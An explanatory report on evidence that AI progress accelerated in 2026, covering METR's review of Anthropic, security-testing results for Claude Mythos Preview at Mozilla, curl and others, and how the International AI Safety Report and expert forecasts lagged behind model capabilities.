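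Other companies could use the same scale, which would allow comparisons. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI judge work done by AI. The share of tasks Claude leads also can't be converted directly into how much faster the company works. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work and people are still busy with the rest, the company may not move much faster.

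Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, used this figure in several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. This conclusion assumes that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before. It is Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

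That assumption may be too generous. In the study of GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, autonomous agents were associated with 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relationship between code and finished work held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work. GitHub releases and AI research are very different, so the similarity to METR's estimate may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that results could grow much less than code.

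In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's.

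METR has good reason to distrust such estimates, since the programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But even if staff were right about some of their work, the company could still be progressing only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go about twice as fast:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.

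### Could the benchmark scores be misleading?

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of method. But every version uses benchmark scores, so any faults in those scores would affect them all.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scores may show a jump rather than a faster trend. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this, Ord estimates progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the imaginary index, if 6 of the year's 22.8 points came from a single jump, the other 16.8 would be 1.4 times the old 12.

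The difference matters most for predictions, because a faster trend can continue on its own, but another jump of this kind would need another much larger training run. Even on Ord's reading, progress has sped up.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. It has also seen Anthropic's data on computing power, which Ord has not. These are reasons to give METR's estimate more weight than Ord's, but readers have to trust evidence that they can't examine.

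Another possibility is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. Anthropic has sped up less when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less well tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Catching up would be a poor basis for predicting further acceleration, because a company can't keep catching up once it is in the lead.

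Public data provides some support for METR's result. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked it expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Epoch AI also found an acceleration across many developers, though this is weaker support. Epoch fitted straight and curved trends to older results and checked which best predicted results it had held back. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which began to appear about a year before the change METR found at Anthropic, so its finding doesn't confirm that AI is speeding up its own development.

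AECI also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check so, like METR's time horizon, it may exaggerate progress in other kinds of work. It could also understate progress. METR points out that mathematics scores haven't risen much faster, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say which findings depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

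Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and METR's team disagreed about some of it. But it would at least have let outsiders see what the disagreement was about. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

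The second reason is serious, because if METR is right that faster progress brings danger sooner, publishing a guide to speeding up progress could do harm. But outsiders can't easily tell which cuts were meant to prevent that harm and which protected the business. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 10 November offered shares worth up to $64.4 billion.

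A separate arrangement gives METR more freedom. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR employees can publish their assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. Those details could include important evidence about why progress is speeding up.

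### From "less than 2" to crossing the threshold

The review changed some well-informed people's minds. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The review changed thezvi's views only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same thing about themselves.

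Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already, based on her reading of the review and the company's policy. McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic soon stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold, citing the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models.

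In about three months, Anthropic went from telling the public that the speed-up was less than twofold to declaring that it had crossed the threshold. METR's review may have contributed to this, but Anthropic had the underlying data all along, and by METR's calculation Anthropic's own figures had already reached 1.97 in August. The estimate was so uncertain and so close to the threshold that a small change in the data or the method could have moved it to either side.

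Four days after METR published its review, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which became the leader on Epoch's index, and Claude Mythos 5.2, another version of the same underlying model.

Anthropic has not announced any new safeguards in response to crossing the threshold, and said in the filing only that it was evaluating the implications. Rodriguez wants the company to carry out the measures it had planned for this point, including security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

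## How companies and regulators responded to tests of Claude Mythos Preview

METR had to work inside Anthropic to examine the models the company was holding back in autumn 2026. That spring, Anthropic had given another unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to dozens of organisations so they could look for security flaws in their own software. Several published their results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser, while a scan of the file-transfer tool curl found one minor vulnerability.

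### Who got the model

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It didn't plan to release the model to the public, because attackers could use the model's skills too.

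Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By 21 August it had put a successor, Mythos 5, into its code-scanning product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it expanded a scheme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

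### What security teams had assumed

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that, a few months before the announcement, open-source maintainers knew AI-written bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop". Checking these reports took much more time and money than producing them. Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on risky parts of its code, and found that the models raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

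That judgement was already out of date when Mythos Preview was announced. Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, says the AI-assisted reports he receives improved around March 2026. Both accounts date from after the announcement, so hindsight may have exaggerated the contrast.

### XBOW's trial

XBOW, which sells AI-run security tests of live websites, had access to the model before it was announced. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten experts from across the company examined the model's judgement, reading of code and work on live systems. XBOW also ran the model on an internal benchmark of open-source applications frozen at versions with known flaws. To pass a case, a model must prove within 80 actions that the flaw is exploitable.

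Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. A 42% reduction would lower the number of missed flaws from 40 in 100 to about 23, or from 10 in 100 to about 6. Ziegler doesn't give the number of cases, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

By the time XBOW published its results on 12 May, GPT-5.5 was available and was a more useful comparison than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller. Anthropic had also said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. Ziegler found that at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview wasn't the best choice on XBOW's benchmarks, and a buyer would often do better to give GPT-5.5 more time. When Anthropic later cited the trial, it quoted XBOW's praise for the model's precision per token but left out the finding about cost.

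The model was also poor at judging whether a command was safe to run on a customer's website. It was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model for which XBOW had tuned the prompts.

XBOW concluded that access to the live site often matters more than access to the source code, and that customers benefit from a choice of models. Both conclusions favour XBOW's own business, because it tests live sites with several models.

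### Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times the 22 fixes in Firefox 148 that came from Opus 4.6, but the change of model does not explain the whole increase.

Between the two releases, Mozilla built its own harness, which writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and discards those it can't reproduce. Many copies run in parallel, each searching one file. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better harness for the results, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It could measure this by running Opus 4.6 in the finished harness on a frozen copy of the old code.

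Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 low. Mozilla bases a high rating mainly on the type of crash, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has built a working attack. An attacker would usually have to combine several bugs to take over the browser.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and Mozilla estimates that about 37 came from running other models through the same system. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, which is a reason for caution, but it published some of the detailed bug reports, so other engineers can judge their quality.

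### One vulnerability in curl

Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview and waited for weeks, then accepted when someone who already had the model offered to run the scan for him. daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes the resulting report, which arrived on 6 May. The model had analysed 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours checking them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that weren't security problems, nearly all of them real.

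Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. But he noted that those tools came first and had easier bugs to find. A fair comparison would run each tool on the same earlier version of the code.

The scan's setup may also have affected what it found. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one session of a general coding agent usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line project. Cloudflare therefore ran about 50 agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one place, and had a separate agent try to disprove each finding. One scan of curl, by a person Stenberg doesn't name, is weak evidence of the most the model could have found.

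Later findings suggest that the scan missed some vulnerabilities. By about late May, midway through preparing its next release, the curl team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for one release. Most were probably already in the code that Mythos Preview had analysed. Stenberg has no scanning product to sell, but he says he takes criticism of curl personally, so he would be glad to believe a clean result.

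### Was Mythos Preview better than other models?

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. XBOW's figures show that it does find them better than Opus 4.6, though Schneier has a better case when the comparison is with GPT-5.5.

Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Other leading models found many of the same flaws when given the same harness, but they often stopped after describing a flaw. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious one and prove that the combination worked. The more expensive model may therefore add little for a company that only wants a list of bugs, but a lot for one that has to decide which bugs are urgent. Cloudflare sells protection for applications that haven't yet installed a fix, so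 it benefits if readers worry about unpatched flaws.

Klarich (2026) reports in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, scanned over 130 products using Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. That month the company published 26 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software flaws; it usually publishes fewer than five. Because it used the three models together, it can't isolate Mythos Preview's contribution.

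One CVE can cover many bugs, so CVE counts are easy to misread. Palo Alto's 26 CVEs covered 75 separate issues. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the figure of 75, while Anthropic describes the same release as having over five times the usual number of patches. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it had found internally in Firefox 150 under three CVEs, so a CVE count would make its record release look small. A flyingpenguin blog post, *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim*, argues that Palo Alto's own list of security notices contradicts the company's account.

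Klarich also warned that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven attacks became normal, and recommended several Palo Alto products. The scan supports his claim that the models find flaws, but does not show how soon attackers would have equally good models.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic said on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

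People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and as serious as the model had said. Applying that rate to all 6,202 gives

0.624 × 6,202 ≈ 3,870.

Anthropic uses this calculation to predict nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The prediction holds only if the checked cases are typical of the rest, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which cases to check.

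By then, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the rate at 6% (97 patches for 1,596 reports) because it counts bugs of every severity. Both figures come from early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. Even so, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

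The 90-day convention protects users, but it also delays evidence about what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by more than half in 90 days. Anthropic reduced the problem by publishing a cryptographic hash for many unpatched flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It reveals nothing useful about the text but almost certainly changes if the text does. Once Anthropic publishes a flaw's details, readers can check that the company had already written them down in April. This partly answers Schneier's complaint that Anthropic expects people to trust it, though a hash can't show how serious a flaw is.

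### What changed, and what prompted it

| Organisation | Change | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Over 100 people contributed code to the effort; plans to scan every code change | Its own tests, starting with Opus 4.6 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Patched its products and began a second scan | Its own tests of several models |
| Cloudflare | Adapted its scanning harness to Mythos Preview | Its own test |
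| Oracle | Critical patches every month from May 2026, not just every quarter | AI in general, with no test result given |
| Security teams that Cloudflare spoke to | A two-hour limit for installing patches | Apparently the news about Mythos Preview |
| curl | Its lead developer spends nearly all his time on security reports | Outside researchers using AI |

Oracle had access to Mythos Preview, so its own results may have influenced the new schedule, but in its announcement Oracle mentioned only the general effect of AI on finding and fixing flaws. Customers who run Oracle's software themselves still have to test and install the monthly patches.

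The two-hour limit on patching shows the danger of reacting to news without testing the response. Cloudflare points out that a company that needs a day to check that a patch hasn't broken anything can meet the limit only by skipping the check. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that an attacker who exploits one flaw can't get far. This takes longer than setting a deadline, but it doesn't depend on how good the next model is.

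The pressure on curl began before Anthropic announced anything. By late May, the project was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg wanted companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but expected no significant change. He also said he might soon have to work fewer hours for some breathing space. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security followed in August.

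Mozilla also changed its rules for paying outsiders who report bugs. According to its security blog, attackanddefense.dev, outsiders must now supply a test case that reproduces the problem, and Mozilla's own tools get seven days to find a new bug first. Mozilla says it added the seven-day rule because of duplicate reports and because outsiders were finding bugs before its tools did.

### Governments and supervisors

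The American government's best-documented intervention affected who could use the models. According to notices listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls. Companies that relied on Mythos 5 for their security work needed to have a second model ready.

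Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its warning about outdated risk analyses after the AI Security Institute's December results for two OpenAI models. The warning came almost eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its precautions were familiar, as was Anthropic's advice in May, which included installing patches sooner, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs. This advice goes out of date slowly because it also works against human attackers.

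Central banks and financial supervisors would find it harder to tell banks how quickly to patch, because a count of bugs in Firefox is weak evidence about a bank's payment systems, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. The most useful evidence would be how many flaws each bank found in its own systems and how long it took to fix them safely. Supervisors could ask for those figures without access to the model.

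### How a company can keep its view current

A company without early access can test models itself instead of relying on announcements. It can keep a private set of its own past tasks and run them on each major new model, much as XBOW does with its benchmark. Mozilla says that swapping in a new model is trivial now that its system exists, and that building the system early helped when Mythos Preview arrived. Epoch AI has tested six models on its own work, so the approach isn't limited to security. All three organisations are technically skilled, so these examples don't show how common such testing is among ordinary firms.

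A software company might start with 30 security bugs that it has already fixed. It would give each model the code from before each fix and ask it to find the flaw, with the same tools and budget. The engineers who made the fixes would score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Bugs that the company never made public are best, because a new model's training data may include public ones. XBOW's benchmark has this weakness because it uses flaws that people had already found in open-source software.

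The set should also include code with no known flaws. According to Cloudflare, a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not they exist. A test containing only real bugs would reward a model that flags all code as flawed.

The company should record the exact version of the model it tests. Developers often let customers request a model through an alias, such as a name ending in "latest", and can later point that alias to a newer model. The customer's software keeps running, but the earlier test no longer covers the model it uses. Product names can be just as vague. "Mythos" has referred to Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and even "Mythos Preview" wasn't one fixed model, since a later checkpoint completed a simulated attack that an earlier one had failed. Where the developer offers a fixed version, the company should use it for both the test and the real work. Developers eventually withdraw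 old versions, so the company should save the model's answers as well as its scores.

Before running the test, the company should write down which result would change its plans. For example, it might decide to scan all its code every month if a model finds at least 24 of the 30 bugs and raises no more than ten false alarms. Otherwise, managers can easily interpret any score as support for what they already wanted to do.

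### What 30 tasks can show

Thirty tasks give only a rough estimate of how good a model is. If it solves 18 (60%), the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 75%. A model that fails 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of solving all 30 (0.9^30), so if that failure rate would be unacceptable, 30 successes aren't enough reason for a company to let a model work unchecked.

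Comparing two models on the same tasks is more informative, because the company can ignore the tasks on which they did equally well. Suppose the old model solves 18 tasks and the new one solves 24. The strength of the evidence that the new model is better depends on how many tasks only the old model solved. If the models were equally good, a task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either.

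| Solved only by the new model | Solved only by the old model | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 3 | 15% |

The score rises from 18 to 24 in all four rows, but only the first row meets the usual 5% standard. An improvement as large as the one XBOW found could therefore go undetected. Cutting 12 failures by 42% would leave 7, raising the score from 18 to 23. Even if the new model gained five successes and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance 6% of the time, which is just above the 5% standard.

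With 90 tasks, the same 42% reduction would take the failures from 36 to 21. If the new model solved 20 tasks that the old one had failed and failed 5 that the old one had solved, a split that uneven would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. Running 30 tasks three times each reduces the effect of luck in any one run, but it can't replace running 90 tasks because the company still learns about only 30.

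Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a company tests ten new models in a year, none of them really better than the old one, and accepts a 5% risk of error each time, it has up to a 40% chance of at least one misleading result:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

A company can guard against this by keeping a second set of tasks in reserve and using it only when results from the first suggest a change of plan. The first set of 30 tasks is enough for a small decision that is easy to reverse, such as giving a few engineers a new model to try. Before changing its patching schedule or moving staff, the company should run the second set too.

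## The International AI Safety Report and expert forecasts

A company can test new models on its own work, but most governments have no testing team and depend on other people's summaries. The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, is written for these governments and came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Many of its claims about what AI can do rest on what "most experts agree", so they can change only after most experts change their minds.

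### Who writes it and who checks it

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The UK government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and he and his colleagues produced a first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), in six months.

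*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the institute Bengio founded, names the UN climate panel's reports as the inspiration for the AI report. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but for the AI report they only nominate advisers, who give technical comments, and the writers decide what to include.

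Even so, the report takes about a year to produce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning phase from February to July 2025, after which a team of more than 30 wrote the text. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The combined draft then went to the government nominees, 24 senior advisers, about 30 civil-society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers have to consider all the comments they receive, but they don't need everyone to agree.

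| | Evidence up to | Published | Newest models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3 and DeepSeek R1 in a note |
| First Key Update | August 2025 or later | 15 October 2025 | GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Second edition | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 |

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report was published 55 days after its last evidence, and the second about 65 days after, which is much faster than a typical journal article. However, the report summarises published research, which had its own delays before publication. For example, the second edition cites METR's finding that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. The report also contains little about models that developers use internally, because outsiders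 know little about them.

The International AI Safety Report is timed for international summits. The interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition for the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second for the India summit in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the second edition came out.

### The note about o3

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was out of date before it was published. After the writing period ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early results from its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a two-page note at the front, in which he wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought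 out of reach.

The note also mentions DeepSeek R1, which came out on 20 January, so Bengio was still editing the note within nine days of its publication. He could work that quickly because he signed it alone, as chair.

The main text stayed as it was. Footnotes in the key findings and the chapters on capabilities refer readers to the note, where Bengio asks them to read all the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities". He couldn't say which assessments would have been different, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on real work. A policymaker who wanted to know whether the chapter on cyber-attacks was still accurate had to guess. Including the warning was still much better than publishing without one, because readers knew in which direction the text was likely to be wrong.

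### Why the writers added Key Updates

By autumn 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) no longer thought one publication a year was enough. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, they introduced the first Key Update, a shorter document on recent developments, explaining that significant changes can happen within months and "sometimes weeks".

The update covers the spread of reasoning models, which had gone from a novelty to the norm among leading models. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in more than 100 subjects, had risen from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article published with the update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that scores on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year.

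The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) dates another update, on safeguards and risk management, to 25 November 2025. The department's page still mentioned only two Key Updates when last revised on 1 June 2026. By then, the report's second edition had been out for four months and its newest evidence was six months old.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a report published on 1 July by a UN panel that Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN report has a wider scope than the International AI Safety Report, and includes education, agriculture, human rights and child safety. Bengio's team had limited the second edition of the safety report to frontier risks, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work, so a government that wants to know what the newest models can do can't simply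 use the UN report instead.

### One claim in two editions

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report lists things that, according to most experts, AI can't do. In January 2025 one item was "Independently executing long projects, such as multi-day programming or research projects". In February 2026 it was "Independently executing multi-day projects". The later version is slightly broader, since it no longer mentions programming or research, but a reader comparing the two would conclude that little had happened.

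The evidence elsewhere in the same documents had changed a great deal.

| Date | Claim about long work | Evidence on task length |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI can't carry out multi-day programming or research projects | Agents completed nearly 40% of 77 tasks, about as many as people limited to 30 minutes per task |
| October 2025 | Agents can complete some multi-step tasks, with limited reliability | 50% success on tasks of over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier |
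| February 2026 | AI can't carry out multi-day projects | 50% success on tasks of just over two hours, and 80% on tasks of about 25 minutes |

The claim was reasonable both times, since two hours is well short of several days. But it gave readers no warning, because a claim that AI has not reached a threshold stays the same however close AI gets. Less than three weeks after the second edition, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was over 14 hours, later corrected to about 12. By November 2026, new METR results reportedly showed models completing tasks that have checkable answers and take a person a working week. For such tasks, the claim had lasted less than ten months. It may still hold for projects that depend on judgement, where METR found models weaker.

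The wording of a neighbouring item became more cautious while the models improved. The first edition said AI could do "small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks", and the second said it could write and debug code for "narrow, well-defined" ones. Perhaps the writers had become more aware of how benchmarks can mislead, a problem that both editions discuss at length and the second calls the "evaluation gap".

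Readers also saw different versions of the same finding, depending on which document they read. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), the press release for the second edition, refers to software tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours". The edition's summary of key developments refers to "about half an hour". Both are defensible, because "multiple hours" fits a 50% success rate and "about half an hour" fits an 80% one, but neither passage gives the rate. "AI succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people two hours, as of November 2025" would have been just as short and much easier to update.

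### An old growth rate in a new edition

Bengio and colleagues wrote that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, and that if this continued, AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at an 80% success rate.

The first Key Update already contained signs of a faster trend. The 50% horizon it reported rose from 18 minutes to two hours in a year, which is 2.7 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The figures in the accompanying article, from 40 minutes to two hours between January and August 2025, give the same rate, though a single year is a short period on which to base a trend. The second edition gave only the slower rate. That rate is consistent with its 80% horizons, which rose from under 10 minutes to about 30 in a year, a doubling time of at most 7.6 months.

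At that rate, a 30-minute horizon at the end of November 2025 would have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in June 2027. A model reached that length 13 months earlier, on 8 May 2026. METR had changed its tasks in January, which may explain a little of the difference.

Some of the second edition is much less likely to go out of date. It includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible. A range this wide is hard to prove wrong, but a ministry would struggle to plan around it. The lowest scenario is already partly out of date. It describes AI in 2030 doing tasks that take people hours, with poor reliability. By the end of 2026 the best models could do longer tasks than that, though they may not have passed the scenario on reliability or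 on learning new skills.

### What a yearly cycle costs

On the day before the second edition came out, the newest evidence in the first edition was 14 months old. In that time, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows fourfold, and one that doubles every four months grows 11-fold. With the October update, the newest evidence was never more than about ten months old, which reduces those factors to 2.8 and 6. Two updates a year would help more than faster reviewing, because the writers already publish within about nine weeks of their last evidence.

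Stanford University's AI Index, another yearly survey, has a similar problem. It usually comes out in April and mainly covers the previous calendar year, so a result from January is about 15 months old at publication and one from December is about four months old. Much of the Index covers investment, patents, jobs and legislation, for which yearly figures are normal, but its benchmark charts are worth checking against a newer source.

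Yearly reports are still useful for things that change slowly. The second edition's explanations of how developers train a model and why a country can't recall an open model will probably be sound for years. But Bengio and colleagues call reviews of AI capability, including their own, "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

### What experts expected of 2026

Publishing the experts' agreed view more often won't be enough if the experts themselves are behind. Forecasts are a good way to check whether they are, because forecasts can be compared with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts for numerical predictions.

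In its survey of April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast was that the best 80% time horizon would rise from a baseline of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The 8 May figure of 3 hours 6 minutes came during the survey or just after it closed. It was already 1.6 hours above the baseline, and the experts had expected an increase of 1.9 hours over eight months. Their forecast would be right only if the horizon grew by about a tenth in the rest of the year. If it kept doubling even at the slow rate of once every seven months, it would reach 6.7 hours.

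The panel also forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems designed to limit the chance that models have seen them in training. The first Key Update reported that the best model had solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The experts' median forecast for 2026 was 14%, and a model has since reached 33%. That result comes from one problem set, and a model could do worse on another, so it is weaker evidence than the time horizon.

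In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues included earlier forecasts from the institute about FrontierMath. Experts gave even odds that AI would score 55% on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier. If it did at least as well on the easier problems, it had passed both scores, reaching 75% more than three years early, though Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark may have raised its results.

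In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record. Such a tripling of the pace is at the high end of what METR considered possible at Anthropic in November. METR's best estimate was a doubling, so both groups' answers still look reasonable.

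### Old information or fast benchmarks?

One explanation for the low forecasts is that the experts were extrapolating from old information. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 is 1.18 doublings. Spread over the eight months or so from the survey to the end of the year, that gives

8 / 1.18 ≈ 6.8 months per doubling.

This is almost exactly the seven-month rate that METR published in March 2025 and the second edition repeated. METR's January 2026 table showed leading models' 50% horizons doubling in less than four months. A median combines many people's reasoning, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if experts knew roughly how good the models were but had an outdated idea of how fast they were improving.

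METR didn't publish its result for Claude Mythos Preview until 8 May, so an expert who answered in April could have read everything published by then and still not have known the result.

The other explanation is that benchmark results improve faster than the abilities experts have in mind. An expert asked about an 80% time horizon may picture a programmer handing three hours of ordinary work to an AI, and give a low number because AI still fails at such work so often. That number would be a mistaken forecast of METR's chart, but it might accurately reflect how useful AI is.

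Trials with people support this second explanation. Before both METR's first programming trial and the laboratory biology trial, experts predicted that AI would help people much more than it did. If they had been remembering weaker models, they should have predicted too little help. These were different experts, though, predicting the effects of 2025 models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

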